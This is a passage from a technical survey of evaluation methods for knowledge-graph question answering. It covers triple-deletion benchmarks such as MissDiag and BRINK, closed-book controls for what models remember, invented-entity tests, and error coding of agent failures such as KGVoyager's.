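They also report a repair that needs no further training. They give the network's candidate answers to RoG's fine-tuned language model, along with relation paths predicted from the question, and accuracy on the restructured CWQ questions reaches 51.43%. The same language model scores 45.62% without the predicted paths, so the paths add 5.8 points and the rest of the improvement comes from the change of model. The language model scores 56.4% on the original questions, so the paths recover about half of what it lost to rewording.

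The candidate lists are also odd. The network was right on 24.19% of the questions for which it returned at least one candidate. If this figure comes from the run that scored 0.68%, that run's 24 correct answers imply that only about 100 of the 3,531 questions had candidates. A network that scores every entity in a subgraph should nearly always return something, so this many empty lists would suggest faulty input. If the figure comes from a different run, 0.68% is the wrong baseline for measuring the repair.

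### Removing triples in four ways

Another approach is to leave the question alone and damage the evidence. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, do this for 1,050 questions from a benchmark called KGQAGen-10k, each with a small graph of supporting triples. They give the graph directly to 13 systems, which removes most of the uncertainty about what the original retriever found. They then delete triples in four ways:

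- Random removal treats all triples alike.
- Source-context removal takes triples that touch a topic entity but not an answer.
- Relation-level removal starts with the most common relation and deletes its triples before moving on to the next.
- Answer-adjacent removal takes triples that touch an answer, then those one hop further away.

The severity $\alpha$ sets how many triples to delete. For a graph of $n$ triples, the budget is $\alpha n$ rounded to a whole number, with at least one triple deleted and at least one kept. At 30% severity, a graph of ten triples loses three. The loss for question $i$ is

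$$\delta_i = \mu\big(f(q_i, G_i), A_i^*\big) - \mu\big(f(q_i, \widetilde{G}_i), A_i^*\big),$$

where $f$ is the system, $q_i$ the question, $G_i$ the full graph and $\widetilde{G}_i$ the damaged one. The metric $\mu$, usually F1, compares the output with the gold answers $A_i^*$. A positive value is a loss and a negative value a gain. The table gives the average loss at 30% severity for six of the systems.

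| System | F1 with full graph | Answer-adjacent | Random | Relation-level | Source-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 11.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | −1.2 |
| NuTrea | 77.2 | 12.2 | 1.9 | −2.7 | −9.9 |
| NSM | 46.7 | 12.1 | 3.0 | −5.2 | −24.1 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | 10.3 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 3.0 |

The first three are trained graph networks, and GNN-RAG uses one of them, ReaRev. KG-GPT prompts a language model with the graph, GoG is an agent, and Qwen2.5-7B is a plain language model that receives the triples as text.

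Removing triples near the answer did the most damage in all 13 systems, lowering F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. This range is a little misleading because a weak system has fewer points to lose. KG-GPT lost the fewest points, but they made up 23% of its F1, close to Qwen2.5-7B's 25%. The ranking of the four removals by damage also stayed much the same when Wang and colleagues accepted answers with the same meaning but different wording.

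A good objection to this result is that the method partly builds it in. If the Jaws question has only its two triples, any severity above zero deletes one of them. Answer-adjacent removal deletes Spielberg's birthplace, so the language model's input no longer mentions Cincinnati. Source-context removal deletes the "directed by" triple and leaves (Steven Spielberg, place of birth, Cincinnati). This breaks the path, but Cincinnati is still the only city in the input, and the model may also have learned in training who directed Jaws. The comparison therefore mainly shows that removing the answer makes a system do worse.

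The budgets aren't always equal either, because source-context removal stops when it runs out of suitable triples and may delete fewer than 30%. When a question needs only one fact, this method can never delete that fact, because its triple contains the answer.

The improvements are partly built in for the same reason. NSM's F1 rises from 46.7 to 70.8 after source-context removal, a larger change than any of the losses. The rule uses the gold answer to decide which triples to keep, so it tends to remove wrong candidates around the topic entity. No real retriever could filter this way. Still, NSM already had the evidence in the full graph and did far better with fewer triples to choose from, so many of its failures with the full graph were reasoning errors. ReaRev gained only 1.2 points from the same removal and evidently had less trouble ignoring irrelevant triples.

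When the triples nearest the answer are removed, the size of the loss is more informative than its rank. Qwen2.5-7B keeps an F1 of 64.0 without them, so some graphs must still contain the answer in other triples, and the model must already know some answers. The results by graph size support the first explanation. Averaged over the four plain language models, the loss was 26.7 points for small graphs but only 7.4 for large ones, which have more room for a second route to the answer. The loss was also about twice as large for questions with several answers as for those with one.

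A cleaner test would check whether a complete path to the answer remains after each deletion, and report the two cases separately. *GRACE* (2026) comes closer by cutting a supporting path directly. It also tests other changes on the same questions, such as adding misleading triples of the right type. It finds that guiding a model towards relevant triples helps when they support the answer, but lowers accuracy when the path is cut. A method that improves reading can therefore make a system worse at handling missing facts.

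### Missing facts that the graph still implies

Deleting a needed triple usually creates a knowledge gap, so a wrong answer is then weak evidence about the retriever. This problem affects the usual way of making a knowledge base incomplete, which is to randomly delete a fixed share of the triples on each gold path. El Khatib and Difallah, for instance, remove between 20% and 80% of them in their tests of XoG.

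Random deletion also leaves many questions easy. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) examined the correct answers that two systems gave after 40% of the needed triples were removed. For 66–81% of these answers, what the system had explored still contained a path of true triples to the answer. For another 12–31%, the language model supplied the answer without any path in the graph. Few correct answers depended on a missing triple that the system had filled in without support from text. A good score on a damaged graph is therefore poor evidence that a system can reason around missing facts.

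Testing a system with no graph at all makes it easier to judge the damage from deleting triples. *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* (2025) reports this baseline for a system that also retrieves text. With DeepSeek-v3 as its language model, the system scores 73.3 on CWQ with the complete graph, 62.0 with 40% of the needed triples deleted, and 54.3 without the graph. The graph therefore contributes 19 points, and the partial deletion removes 11.3 of them. That loss is about 60% of the graph's contribution, but only about 15% of the full score.

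Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, designed the BRINK benchmark to separate knowledge gaps from retrieval errors. They delete the fact that directly answers a question but keep other facts from which a system could infer the answer. For example, one question asks which series the Lumia 610 phone belongs to. They delete the triple that gives the series, Nokia Rise, but keep the triples recording that the Lumia 620 followed the 610 and that the 620 is part of Nokia Rise.

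A program called AMIE3 finds the rules behind such inferences by looking for patterns that recur in the graph. Zhou and colleagues keep rules with a confidence of at least 0.3, where

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{cases where the conditions and the conclusion are both in the graph}}{\text{cases where the conditions are in the graph}}.$$

For each rule, they take up to 30 cases from the graph and delete each case's conclusion, making sure that no deletion removes a condition another case needs. GPT-4 then writes a question about each deleted fact. Random numbers replace entity names so a language model can't answer from memory.

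| Knowledge graph | Triples | Triples deleted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, artificial family trees | 17,615 | 1,830 | 2,165 |
| FB15k-237, from Freebase | 204,087 | 5,904 | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m, from Wikidata | 20,510,107 | 32,101 | 34,651 |

All six systems in the main comparison found the deleted answer less often on the incomplete graph. The drop was smaller for RoG and GNN-RAG, which had trained on BRINK questions, than for systems that only prompt a language model. But RoG did worse than an untrained system when the graph held the same relation in the reverse direction, as with siblings.

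GoG's results show why the test has to track the answer whose direct triple was deleted, as well as the overall score. Many questions have several correct answers, and only one lost its direct triple, so GoG can give a correct answer without giving that one. GoG usually has the language model supply a missing triple from memory, but the numbered entities prevent this. The table shows how often GoG gave at least one correct answer and how often it gave the one whose triple was deleted. The second figure is calculated from the published rates.

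| Graph | Any correct answer | The deleted one |
|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 58% |
| Family, incomplete | 58% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20% | 5% |

On Family, GoG found the deleted answer less than a third as often as it did before the deletions. It mostly gave other answers that were still stated directly in the graph, which is why the first column shows little effect from the deletions.

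Zhou and colleagues then count a failure as a retrieval failure if the system didn't retrieve the alternative path, and as a reasoning failure if it retrieved the path but answered wrongly. Retrieval failures outnumber reasoning failures by about 7 to 3, averaged over datasets and systems. In one retrieval failure, the system needed to connect New York City to Manhattan and Manhattan to the source of its mortgage figures, but it returned a path to Pace University instead. In one reasoning failure, the system had retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton as Ian Holm's spouse, but it answered "Marriage", apparently because of unrelated triples about types of union.

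The 7 to 3 ratio is better evidence of a retrieval problem than a count on a randomly damaged graph, because an alternative path to the answer remained in the graph. To check that the questions were answerable, Zhou and colleagues gave language models that path and the rule. GPT-3.5 recovered 84–88% of the deleted answers and GPT-4o 90–94%. So even with perfect retrieval and the rule, these models would still make some errors.

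The check doesn't show that the remaining facts establish the answer, and a confidence threshold of 0.3 is low. In another example from the benchmark, two men are inferred to be brothers because one is a child's father and the other is the child's uncle. But the uncle could be the mother's brother. A careful system might retrieve both facts and decline to draw the conclusion, and BRINK would count this as a reasoning failure. Confidence understates a rule's reliability when the graph lacks some true conclusions, so the problem may be smaller than the threshold suggests. For the weaker rules, though, the remaining facts only make the answer likely, so the missing fact is still partly a knowledge gap.

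## Telling retrieved facts from facts the model remembers

BRINK's numbered entities stop a language model from answering from memory, but most benchmarks keep the real names. A model that receives the Jaws question with an empty subgraph can still answer "Cincinnati", and the retriever then gets credit for a fact it did not find. This is probably how STEM answered 7.34% of the WebQSP questions correctly without the evidence.

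Answers from memory can hide retrieval errors and make a better retriever look less useful than it would be on unfamiliar data. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a retriever finds the evidence for 60% of the questions, and the reader answers 90% of those correctly. If the reader also answers half of the other questions correctly from memory, accuracy is 0.54 + 0.20, or 74%. A researcher who ignored memory would infer that retrieval succeeded for 82% of the questions (0.74/0.90). Raising the actual retrieval rate from 60% to 80% would add only 8 percentage points of accuracy. The same improvement would add 18 points on a private knowledge base, where the reader can't answer from memory.

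To control for what a model remembers, researchers run it without evidence, give it unrelated evidence, look only at questions it can't answer unaided, or use facts it can't have seen in training.

### Closed-book runs

In a closed-book run, the model gets the same questions without evidence, and its score depends heavily on the prompt. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) describes two versions. If the prompt tells the model not to use its own knowledge, the score is a "leak floor", the rate at which the model answers from memory anyway. If the prompt asks for that knowledge, the score is a "parametric ceiling" ("parametric" knowledge is stored in the model's weights). Only the ceiling indicates how many of a system's answers could have come from memory.

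Published rates of answering from memory differ so widely, even on one benchmark, that a rate measured for one system is a poor guide to another. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 76.6% on WebQSP without any paths from the graph. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) deleted a needed fact from small sets of WebQSP triples, and seven open models then answered correctly from their own knowledge in at most 4.7% of cases. Those models were not fine-tuned for the task, and the triples left in the prompt may have led them to give a wrong answer or none.

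Benchmark builders also use closed-book runs as a filter. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the files. The builders removed the 190 questions that several models answered correctly, leaving 1,414. The same models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions are too low because the filter kept questions they mostly failed.

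Filters also go out of date. The questions in MuSiQue, released in 2021, were meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3.3-70B reaches an F1 of over 26% on them without that text.

When a model gives the same correct answer with and without the retrieved triples, it may have read the answer in the triples, remembered it or done both. Closed-book testing can estimate how much memory contributes across a set of questions, but it can't show which source the model used for a particular answer.

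It also covers only the facts the questions ask for. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead prompt a model for everything it knows about each of 10,000 entities. They then measure what share of the resulting triples a reference collection supports, and what share of the reference facts the model produced. Applying this method to the entities along an answer path could show whether a model knows the intermediate facts as well as the final one, though the model may know facts that it doesn't list.

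### Another question's subgraph

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, combines several of these controls. The study tests six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 125 questions about Wikidata, in 30,841 trials. Canedo builds a subgraph of 50 triples for each question from the benchmark's SPARQL query, without a retriever. Each subgraph contains the answer path and other real facts about nearby entities. Canedo scores each answer by F1, from 0 to 1, based on the words it shares with the gold answer.

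Studies repeatedly use two prompts. The strict prompt tells the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the triples it used. The permissive prompt lets the model combine those facts with its own knowledge.

Canedo gave each question the subgraph of a different question, which removed the evidence without leaving the prompt empty. F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict prompt and from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive prompt. Nearly all of the remaining 0.231 came from the models' memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions they could answer with no graph and 0.006 on questions they couldn't. The score therefore doesn't show that the models can cope with bad retrieval, and the same retrieval failure on a private graph would leave F1 near zero.

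A model that follows the strict prompt should decline to answer when the facts are about something else, even if it knows the answer, so that prompt's 0.005 doesn't measure reading ability either.

In another experiment, Canedo kept the answer path and replaced the other triples with triples from an unrelated question. Replacing all of them changed F1 by +0.003 (95% interval −0.019 to +0.031). Memory doesn't explain the lack of an effect, because the change was also within the noise (+0.015) on the 48 questions for which the models' unaided score was zero. The models cited irrelevant triples slightly more often, as the share of cited triples that were really in the subgraph fell from 0.914 to 0.888.

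Canedo concludes that developers should focus on retrieving the whole answer path rather than on excluding irrelevant triples. The first half of this advice is well supported, since losing the path hurt performance so much. The second half is less certain because the answer path fills 23 of the 50 places on average, so about half of the prompt stays relevant even after full replacement. The original prompt also contained irrelevant triples, so the experiment swaps one kind of irrelevant triple for another. For the Jaws question, it would replace Spielberg's films with facts about, say, a Korean university, which are probably easier to ignore.

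A separate test addresses this by adding irrelevant triples to the answer path. On the 77 questions that Canedo could compare directly, F1 was 0.752 with the path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50, and none of the differences is distinguishable from zero. Going from 50 to 200 triples changed F1 by +0.007. These results seem to conflict with those for STEM and SubgraphRAG, where extra evidence appeared to lower accuracy. But those systems use real retrievers, whose irrelevant triples are likely to look more like the right ones. The replacement experiment covers only four of the six models.

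### A retracted finding

An early version of Canedo's study reported that graph evidence helped with short questions but harmed answers to longer ones. The runs with a subgraph used the strict prompt, which told the model to use only the provided facts. The runs without one used a prompt that asked the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. Each choice seems sensible by itself, since the strict prompt would be odd with no facts provided, but the runs then differed in both the evidence and the permission to use memory.

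With no facts supplied, F1 was 0.035 under the strict prompt and 0.299 when the prompt allowed the model to use its memory. The next table shows how allowing memory changes the comparison. The memory-allowed scores in the third column are calculated from the published differences.

| Hops | No facts, strict | No facts, memory allowed | Correct subgraph, strict | Gain over strict baseline | Gain over memory baseline |
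|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.172 | 0.823 | +0.809 | +0.651 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.307 | 0.567 | +0.521 | +0.260 |
| 3 | 0.044 | 0.394 | 0.311 | +0.268 | −0.082 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.545 | 0.208 | +0.147 | −0.338 |

The last column, which is the retracted result, turns negative because the models can answer more of the longer questions from memory, but the strict prompt doesn't allow this when the subgraph is present. When both runs use the strict prompt, the subgraph helps at one, two and three hops. At four hops there are only 12 questions, and the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

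The remedy is to use the same prompt in both runs and replace only the block of facts, here with a note that no facts are available. The prompt should restrict the model to the supplied facts if the researcher wants to measure how well it uses that evidence alone, but it has to allow memory if the question is whether adding a graph improves a system that can also use what it remembers.

Canedo's closest match to that second comparison shows gains of 0.699, 0.234 and 0.061 for one, two and three hops, and a loss of 0.120 for four. The two prompts still differ in wording, so this isn't a clean test. But because the result at four hops is negative, the retraction doesn't settle whether graph evidence can harm a model that already knows the answer.

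The difference in prompts also affects the estimate of how much a wrong subgraph suppresses memory. F1 was 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with the wrong ones, a loss of 0.068. The direction of the effect also varied between models. GPT-5 scored higher with a wrong subgraph (0.387) than with none (0.334), whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with a wrong one.

### What limits Canedo's results

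Oddly, the models remember more answers to four-hop questions than to one-hop questions, probably because the questions come from two datasets. All 82 questions with one or two hops are from LC-QuAD 2.0, and all 43 longer ones are from QALD-10, another benchmark over Wikidata. Without a graph, the models score 0.231 on the LC-QuAD 2.0 questions and 0.427 on the QALD-10 questions. Any difference between short and long questions in this study could therefore be a difference between the datasets.

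Many subgraphs also lack the answer. Canedo checked whether each subgraph contained every gold answer, leaving out questions whose answer is a count. All 46 one-hop subgraphs did, as did 30 of 36 at two hops, 11 of 23 at three and 4 of 11 at four. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the linking step picked the wrong Alexander, so the subgraph has triples about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button, from which no reader could answer the question. Because the evidence was incomplete for most of the longest questions, the falling scores in the "correct subgraph" column don't show that models reason badly over long paths.

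Canedo also could not determine how much the strict instruction hurts performance when the evidence is right. The strict prompt requires a line beginning with "Answer:", which the scoring program can easily read, while the permissive prompt produces free text, where the program often misses the answer. The strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 when the program had a backup method for reading free text, but to raise it by 0.039 when it didn't. Both results were statistically significant, so measuring the instruction's effect would require prompts that ask for the same format, not more trials.

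### When documents lower the score

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence can also lower scores when it is text instead of triples. Its benchmark, DeR², is based on theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Doctoral students wrote a question based on each paper, listed the concepts needed to answer it, and collected documents that explain those concepts, along with others on the same topic that don't help. Each model answers with four different inputs: the question alone, the question with the concepts, the question with the relevant documents, and the question with all the documents. The table gives accuracy for five of the 14 models, and the average for all 14.

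| Model | Question alone | All documents | Relevant documents | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | 71.1% | 71.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.2% | 53.7% | 68.3% | 80.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.5% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3% | 40.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% |
| Average of 14 | 55.9% | 51.2% | 62.9% | 75.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models scored lower when given all the documents than when given none. Ying and colleagues attribute this to a failure of "mode switching", in which a model abandons a workable line of reasoning based on its own knowledge and fails to build a new one from the documents.

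Irrelevant documents seem to be a simpler explanation for much of the drop. All 14 models scored higher with only the relevant documents than with the question alone, and the loss appeared when the irrelevant ones were added. Part of the loss may be an artefact, because the experiment cut long inputs to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. If this limit applied to the whole set of documents rather than to each one, adding irrelevant documents would have pushed relevant text out of the prompt. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, both among the newest models tested, improved with the full set, so the problem may be fading.

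DeR² also shows the weakness of closed-book filters. It kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1 failed it three times without help, yet the models in the experiment still answered 55.9% of the questions correctly on average from the question alone. Some may have seen the source papers in training, while others may have worked out the answer. Because these questions call for derivations, a correct closed-book answer isn't proof of memory. This is less of a concern for facts that can't be derived, such as someone's birthplace.

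### Facts that the model can't have seen

Instead of removing known questions, researchers can change the facts. Gu, Bhat and colleagues take 161,000 facts from Wikidata and produce two versions of the same collection of documents. One has the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Every link between entities stays the same, so each question needs the same reasoning in both versions. They define the knowledge advantage as

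$$\mathrm{KA} = P_R - P_S,$$

where $P_R$ is the score with real names and $P_S$ the score with invented ones. In a closed-book run, $P_S$ should be close to zero, so the difference measures memory alone. Letting the model retrieve documents narrows the difference but doesn't eliminate it. So even with retrieval, part of the score on real names depends on familiarity with them. Some of that advantage may lie in the search itself, if the search model also handles familiar names better.

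In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave four OpenAI models access to PrimeKG, a public biomedical knowledge graph, for multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Accuracy changed by no more than 3.4 points in either direction. They then built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases and asked the models questions about it. The models scored 21–23% without the graph, about what guessing among four options would give, and 99–100% with it.

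They conclude that a graph helps only with facts outside a model's training. The fictional graph shows how large the benefit can be when memory is useless, but the result on the public graph is ambiguous. The public graph may have added nothing because the models already knew its facts, or because exam questions need more than the facts it holds. The search returned something for 82% of the questions, but not necessarily what was needed to answer them. A third test put 24 well-known medical facts and 80 fictional ones in the same graph, and scores improved only on the fictional ones. Scores on the known facts could not improve, because the models already got 100% on them.

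Canedo's results also suggest that the conclusion is too broad. The models had almost certainly seen Wikidata in training, yet their F1 was 0.627 with the graph and 0.299 without it when they were free to use memory. A public graph can evidently help a model with facts it has seen but doesn't reliably produce.

Using recent facts is an easier alternative, but a model may still answer correctly without having seen them. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked which of several drugs, all newly approved in 2026, treats a given condition. The models were right about 84% of the time without the graph, although most of the models predated the approvals. A drug's name can hint at its use, since an ending such as "-penem" indicates an antibiotic. Invented names avoid this problem if they contain no such clues.

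Researchers can also change the model. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports training small models on text with the names removed. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a model with 3 billion parameters answered 3.8% of the questions closed-book, compared with 40.3% for the same model trained on ordinary text. Such a model is useful for studying how reading works without memory. It can't show how much an existing system relies on memory, because that system uses a different model.

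### Stored facts that the model doesn't recall

Retrieval can also fail within a model's own memory. Calderon and colleagues' study of single facts showed that strong models often fail to recall facts they have stored. The models were worse at naming the entity that a fact starts from than at answering in the usual direction, but when they could choose from several options, they did equally well in both directions. The strongest models had stored little-known facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of the little-known facts was often more than 25 points lower.

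Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, separate storage from recall by controlling where each fact is stored. They take 150 films from MetaQA's graph and train a LoRA adapter for each, which is a small set of extra weights added to a fixed language model, here Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters. They train each adapter on the film's triples and eight question-answer pairs, then test it on four other questions about the film, with no triples in the prompt.

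On relations with a single answer, such as a film's director, exact match rose from 0.7% without an adapter to 25.0% with the right one. The facts had therefore entered the weights in a form the model could use to answer new questions. Low scores on other relations are partly due to the metric. For a film's descriptive tags, exact match was zero, but 85.4% of the outputs contained a correct tag.

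The researchers then tested whether similarity could identify a useful adapter. For 30 of the films, they removed the film's own adapter from the collection and chose the closest of the 120 others, either by comparing the question with each film's triples or by comparing the adapters' weights. Both methods scored 1.7%, the same as using no adapter, while the film's own adapter scored 30.0%. The methods did match similar films, such as two by the same director, but an adapter for one film doesn't supply the facts about another.

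This experiment shows that a fact can be in the stored weights and still be unavailable because the system loaded the wrong ones, much as a triple can be in the knowledge base but not in the subgraph. However, with the right adapter removed, the search could succeed only if another film's adapter happened to yield the answer. Pulici and colleagues note that matching the film's title would find the right adapter for many questions. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset, and even with the right adapter, the model's answers to most test questions were not exact matches.

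Failures of recall weaken the closed-book control, because a model that fails a question unaided may still have the fact. Suppose a model can't answer the Jaws question from memory because it doesn't connect the film with Spielberg. If a retriever then supplies only the "directed by" triple, seeing Spielberg's name may be enough for the model to recall Cincinnati. The answer looks like a success of retrieval because the closed-book run failed, but half of the path came from memory. Testing each hop as a separate closed-book question would reveal this. The closed-book run should also use the same reasoning setting as the full system, because generating intermediate text improves recall.

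### How prior knowledge shortens the search

Filling in part of the path from memory can help by reducing how much a model needs to retrieve. Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analyse the size of this reduction mathematically in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*. They represent the world's facts as a graph $G^*$ with $n$ entities, and the model's knowledge as part of that graph, $G$. The task is to find a path between two given entities, $s$ and $t$. Each retrieval names an entity and returns one of its neighbours in $G^*$ at random.

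If the model knows nothing, the search can be long even when every entity is linked to every other. A system that reports only links it has seen must collect neighbours of $s$ and $t$ until the two sets meet. By the birthday paradox, this takes on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ retrievals, or about a thousand for a million entities. Random graphs in which the model knows only small, separate clusters of facts also require about $\sqrt{n}$ retrievals, up to slower-growing factors.

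The search becomes short once the known facts join into one large cluster, called a giant component. The system then needs only one link from $s$ into the cluster and one from $t$, because it already knows a route between them. If each retrieval has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of landing in the cluster, each end takes at most $1/\gamma$ tries on average, for a total of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma} = \frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

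With $\gamma = 0.2$, this is ten retrievals, whether the graph has a thousand entities or a billion.

The change from many retrievals to few is abrupt. In a large random graph where each entity has $d$ known links on average, the share $g$ of entities in the giant component satisfies

$$g = 1 - e^{-dg}.$$

For $d$ of 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so there is no giant component. For $d = 2$, the giant component contains about 80% of the entities. Blum and colleagues prove their constant bound for somewhat denser knowledge than this.

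How the stored facts connect matters more than how many there are. In the worst case, the model stores every fact except the only link between two large clusters. That link could attach to almost any entity, so finding it takes on the order of $n$ retrievals, more than a system with no stored facts needs in the fully linked graph.

This theoretical setup leaves out much of what makes question answering hard. Its retriever returns random neighbours, whereas real retrievers use the wording of the question. The links have no relation names, so any route from Jaws to Cincinnati would do, including one through a different film set there. Both ends of the path are given, which fits "How are X and Y related?" better than a question whose answer is unknown. The main results also assume that everything the language model remembers is true. If each remembered link is correct with probability $r$, a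 remembered path of $c$ links is entirely correct with probability about $r^c$, which for three links at 90% is 73%. A system that can check links would need about $c/r^c$ checks to confirm a path, or about four in this example.

An agent may need few searches because it searches well or because its language model has already learned most of the path. Search counts are therefore comparable between two agents only if the agents use the same language model or the graph is new to both models.

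## Reading failures one by one

Researchers read individual failures to find where an agent went wrong and why it stopped, because scores and search counts don't show this. In this method, known as error coding, they draw a sample of wrong answers and read each one's trace, the record of the system's plan, searches, intermediate conclusions and final answer. They then give each failure one label for its primary cause and count the labels.

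Reading failures individually can reveal causes that automatic counts aren't designed to detect. But each team creates its own labels, and teams differ on which errors they attribute to retrieval and which to reasoning.

### Who assigns the labels

A person, a language model or both may label the failures. In *Delegate or Pay*, Terrenzi and Ayvaz (2026) inspected the traces of 50 wrong answers. In *Mindful-RAG*, Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues (2024) read 10% of about 435 errors by hand to find the common types, then used a language model to sort the rest. In *KGVoyager*, Wisam and Li (2026) had a language model classify all 156 of their errors.

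To check the labels, a second labeller can code the same failures independently. Two people who label at random will still agree sometimes, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Agreement on why an answer is wrong can be far lower than agreement on whether it is wrong. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages checked an automatic inspector's verdicts on language models' answers. They agreed with the inspector 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was correct (kappa 0.93). They agreed 50.7% of the time on whether a wrong answer showed one particular kind of reasoning failure, compared with the 45.7% expected by chance (kappa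 0.09).

Most agreement scores for agents are higher. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement between annotators started at 0.3 to 0.4, mainly because of borderline cases, and rose substantially once they had clarified the categories. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Its three experienced annotators scored 0.72 on which agent in a team was at fault and 0.64 on which step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, though another group might have settled on different labels.

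*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for agreement between its annotators, but both reviewed a draft by the same language model, which may have made their labels more alike. For *ReCast* (2026), three language models tried to identify the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. They were unanimous on 766, about half, and 384 went to manual review. Error analyses of knowledge-graph systems seldom report any agreement figure, so agreement on their labels could be anywhere between these results.

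### The first mistake and the last visible one

Labellers can agree on everything that happened in a trace and still blame different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, the earliest step that went off course and led to it, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented it. These can be different steps, and the wrong answer may become visible only after both.

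*DeFA* (2026) describes a failed run from a benchmark of agent failures. One agent finds a table of film rankings at step 12. Another compares two of the rankings at step 16, and the count based on that comparison becomes the output at step 19. The benchmark's annotation and DeFA's automatic method both attribute the failure to step 16, which would make it a reasoning error. Someone who traced the failure back to step 12 would record a retrieval error instead.

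A failure in *PRoH* (Zai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) could be given even more labels. PRoH answers questions from a knowledge hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join more than two entities. A language model extracts the hypergraph from documents. PRoH splits each question into sub-questions and answers them in order. One question asks for a condition that involves heart damage, is influenced by hypertension and often requires beta-blockers and RAS blockers, two kinds of blood-pressure drug. The expected answer is myocardial infarction (a heart attack).

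PRoH's first sub-question left out the drugs. The search found a sentence about "hypertension-mediated organ damage", and PRoH accepted the organ damage as the sub-answer, generated its next sub-question about treatments for it, and returned it as the final answer. One could attribute the failure to the plan dropping a clue, the search finding the wrong passage, the reader accepting it, or the last step not checking the result against the full question. Zai and colleagues classify the case as a reasoning failure, where reasoning is the stage that works through the plan and revises it. Correcting any one of several steps might have been enough, so there may be no single decisive step.

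### KGVoyager and the decision to stop

KGVoyager is an agent that writes SPARQL queries for graphs it has never seen. It searches for the classes, properties and entities that a question mentions, explores how they connect, and tests draft queries until one seems to answer the question. Wisam and Li tested it with four language models on 394 questions about climate research, soil carbon, local government services and computer science publications. They then classified the complete failures, where a model scored an F1 of zero on a question in all three runs.

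| Group | Failures | Share | Main types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query generation or execution | 56 | 36% | Gave up (50), invalid query (6) |
| Concept resolution | 29 | 19% | Wrong class (11), property (9) or entity (9) |
| Answer representation | 28 | 18% | Similar content in a different form |
| Query construction | 20 | 13% | Missing constraint (10), wrong join (10) |
| Other | 23 | 15% | Ambiguous question (10), tie-breaking (3), rare types (10) |

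Wisam and Li use the term "genuine reasoning errors" for failures in concept resolution and query construction, which together make up 31% of all failures. Under the definitions used so far, most are retrieval errors, because a query with the wrong property or join never fetches the needed triple. A missing constraint is closer to a reasoning error, because the query may reach the right facts but fail, for example, to count the distinct values. This classification gives 39 retrieval errors and 10 reasoning errors.

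The 50 cases in which the agent gave up are harder to classify. Wisam and Li describe them as early stopping, mostly by smaller models that seem to struggle with long contexts. In their summary of a typical case, the agent stopped after 20 iterations, spent mostly on searching. The average over all questions was 19.6 iterations, so "early" means before the agent had a usable query, not after unusually few steps. The agent's instructions to use as few tool calls as possible, and to cancel if it can't find a satisfactory query, may also have encouraged it to stop.

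An agent that gives up has usually not retrieved the facts it needed, so its failure is by definition a retrieval error. But each search may have worked correctly, and the attempt ended because the model judged that further searching wasn't worthwhile. To judge this well, the model has to reason about what the question still requires and whether the graph is likely to contain it.

The 50 cases all show the same behaviour, and its label determines which step appears to cause more of the complete failures. If the cases count as retrieval errors, retrieval accounts for 57% of the complete failures and reasoning for 6%. If they count as reasoning errors, retrieval accounts for 25% and reasoning for 38%.

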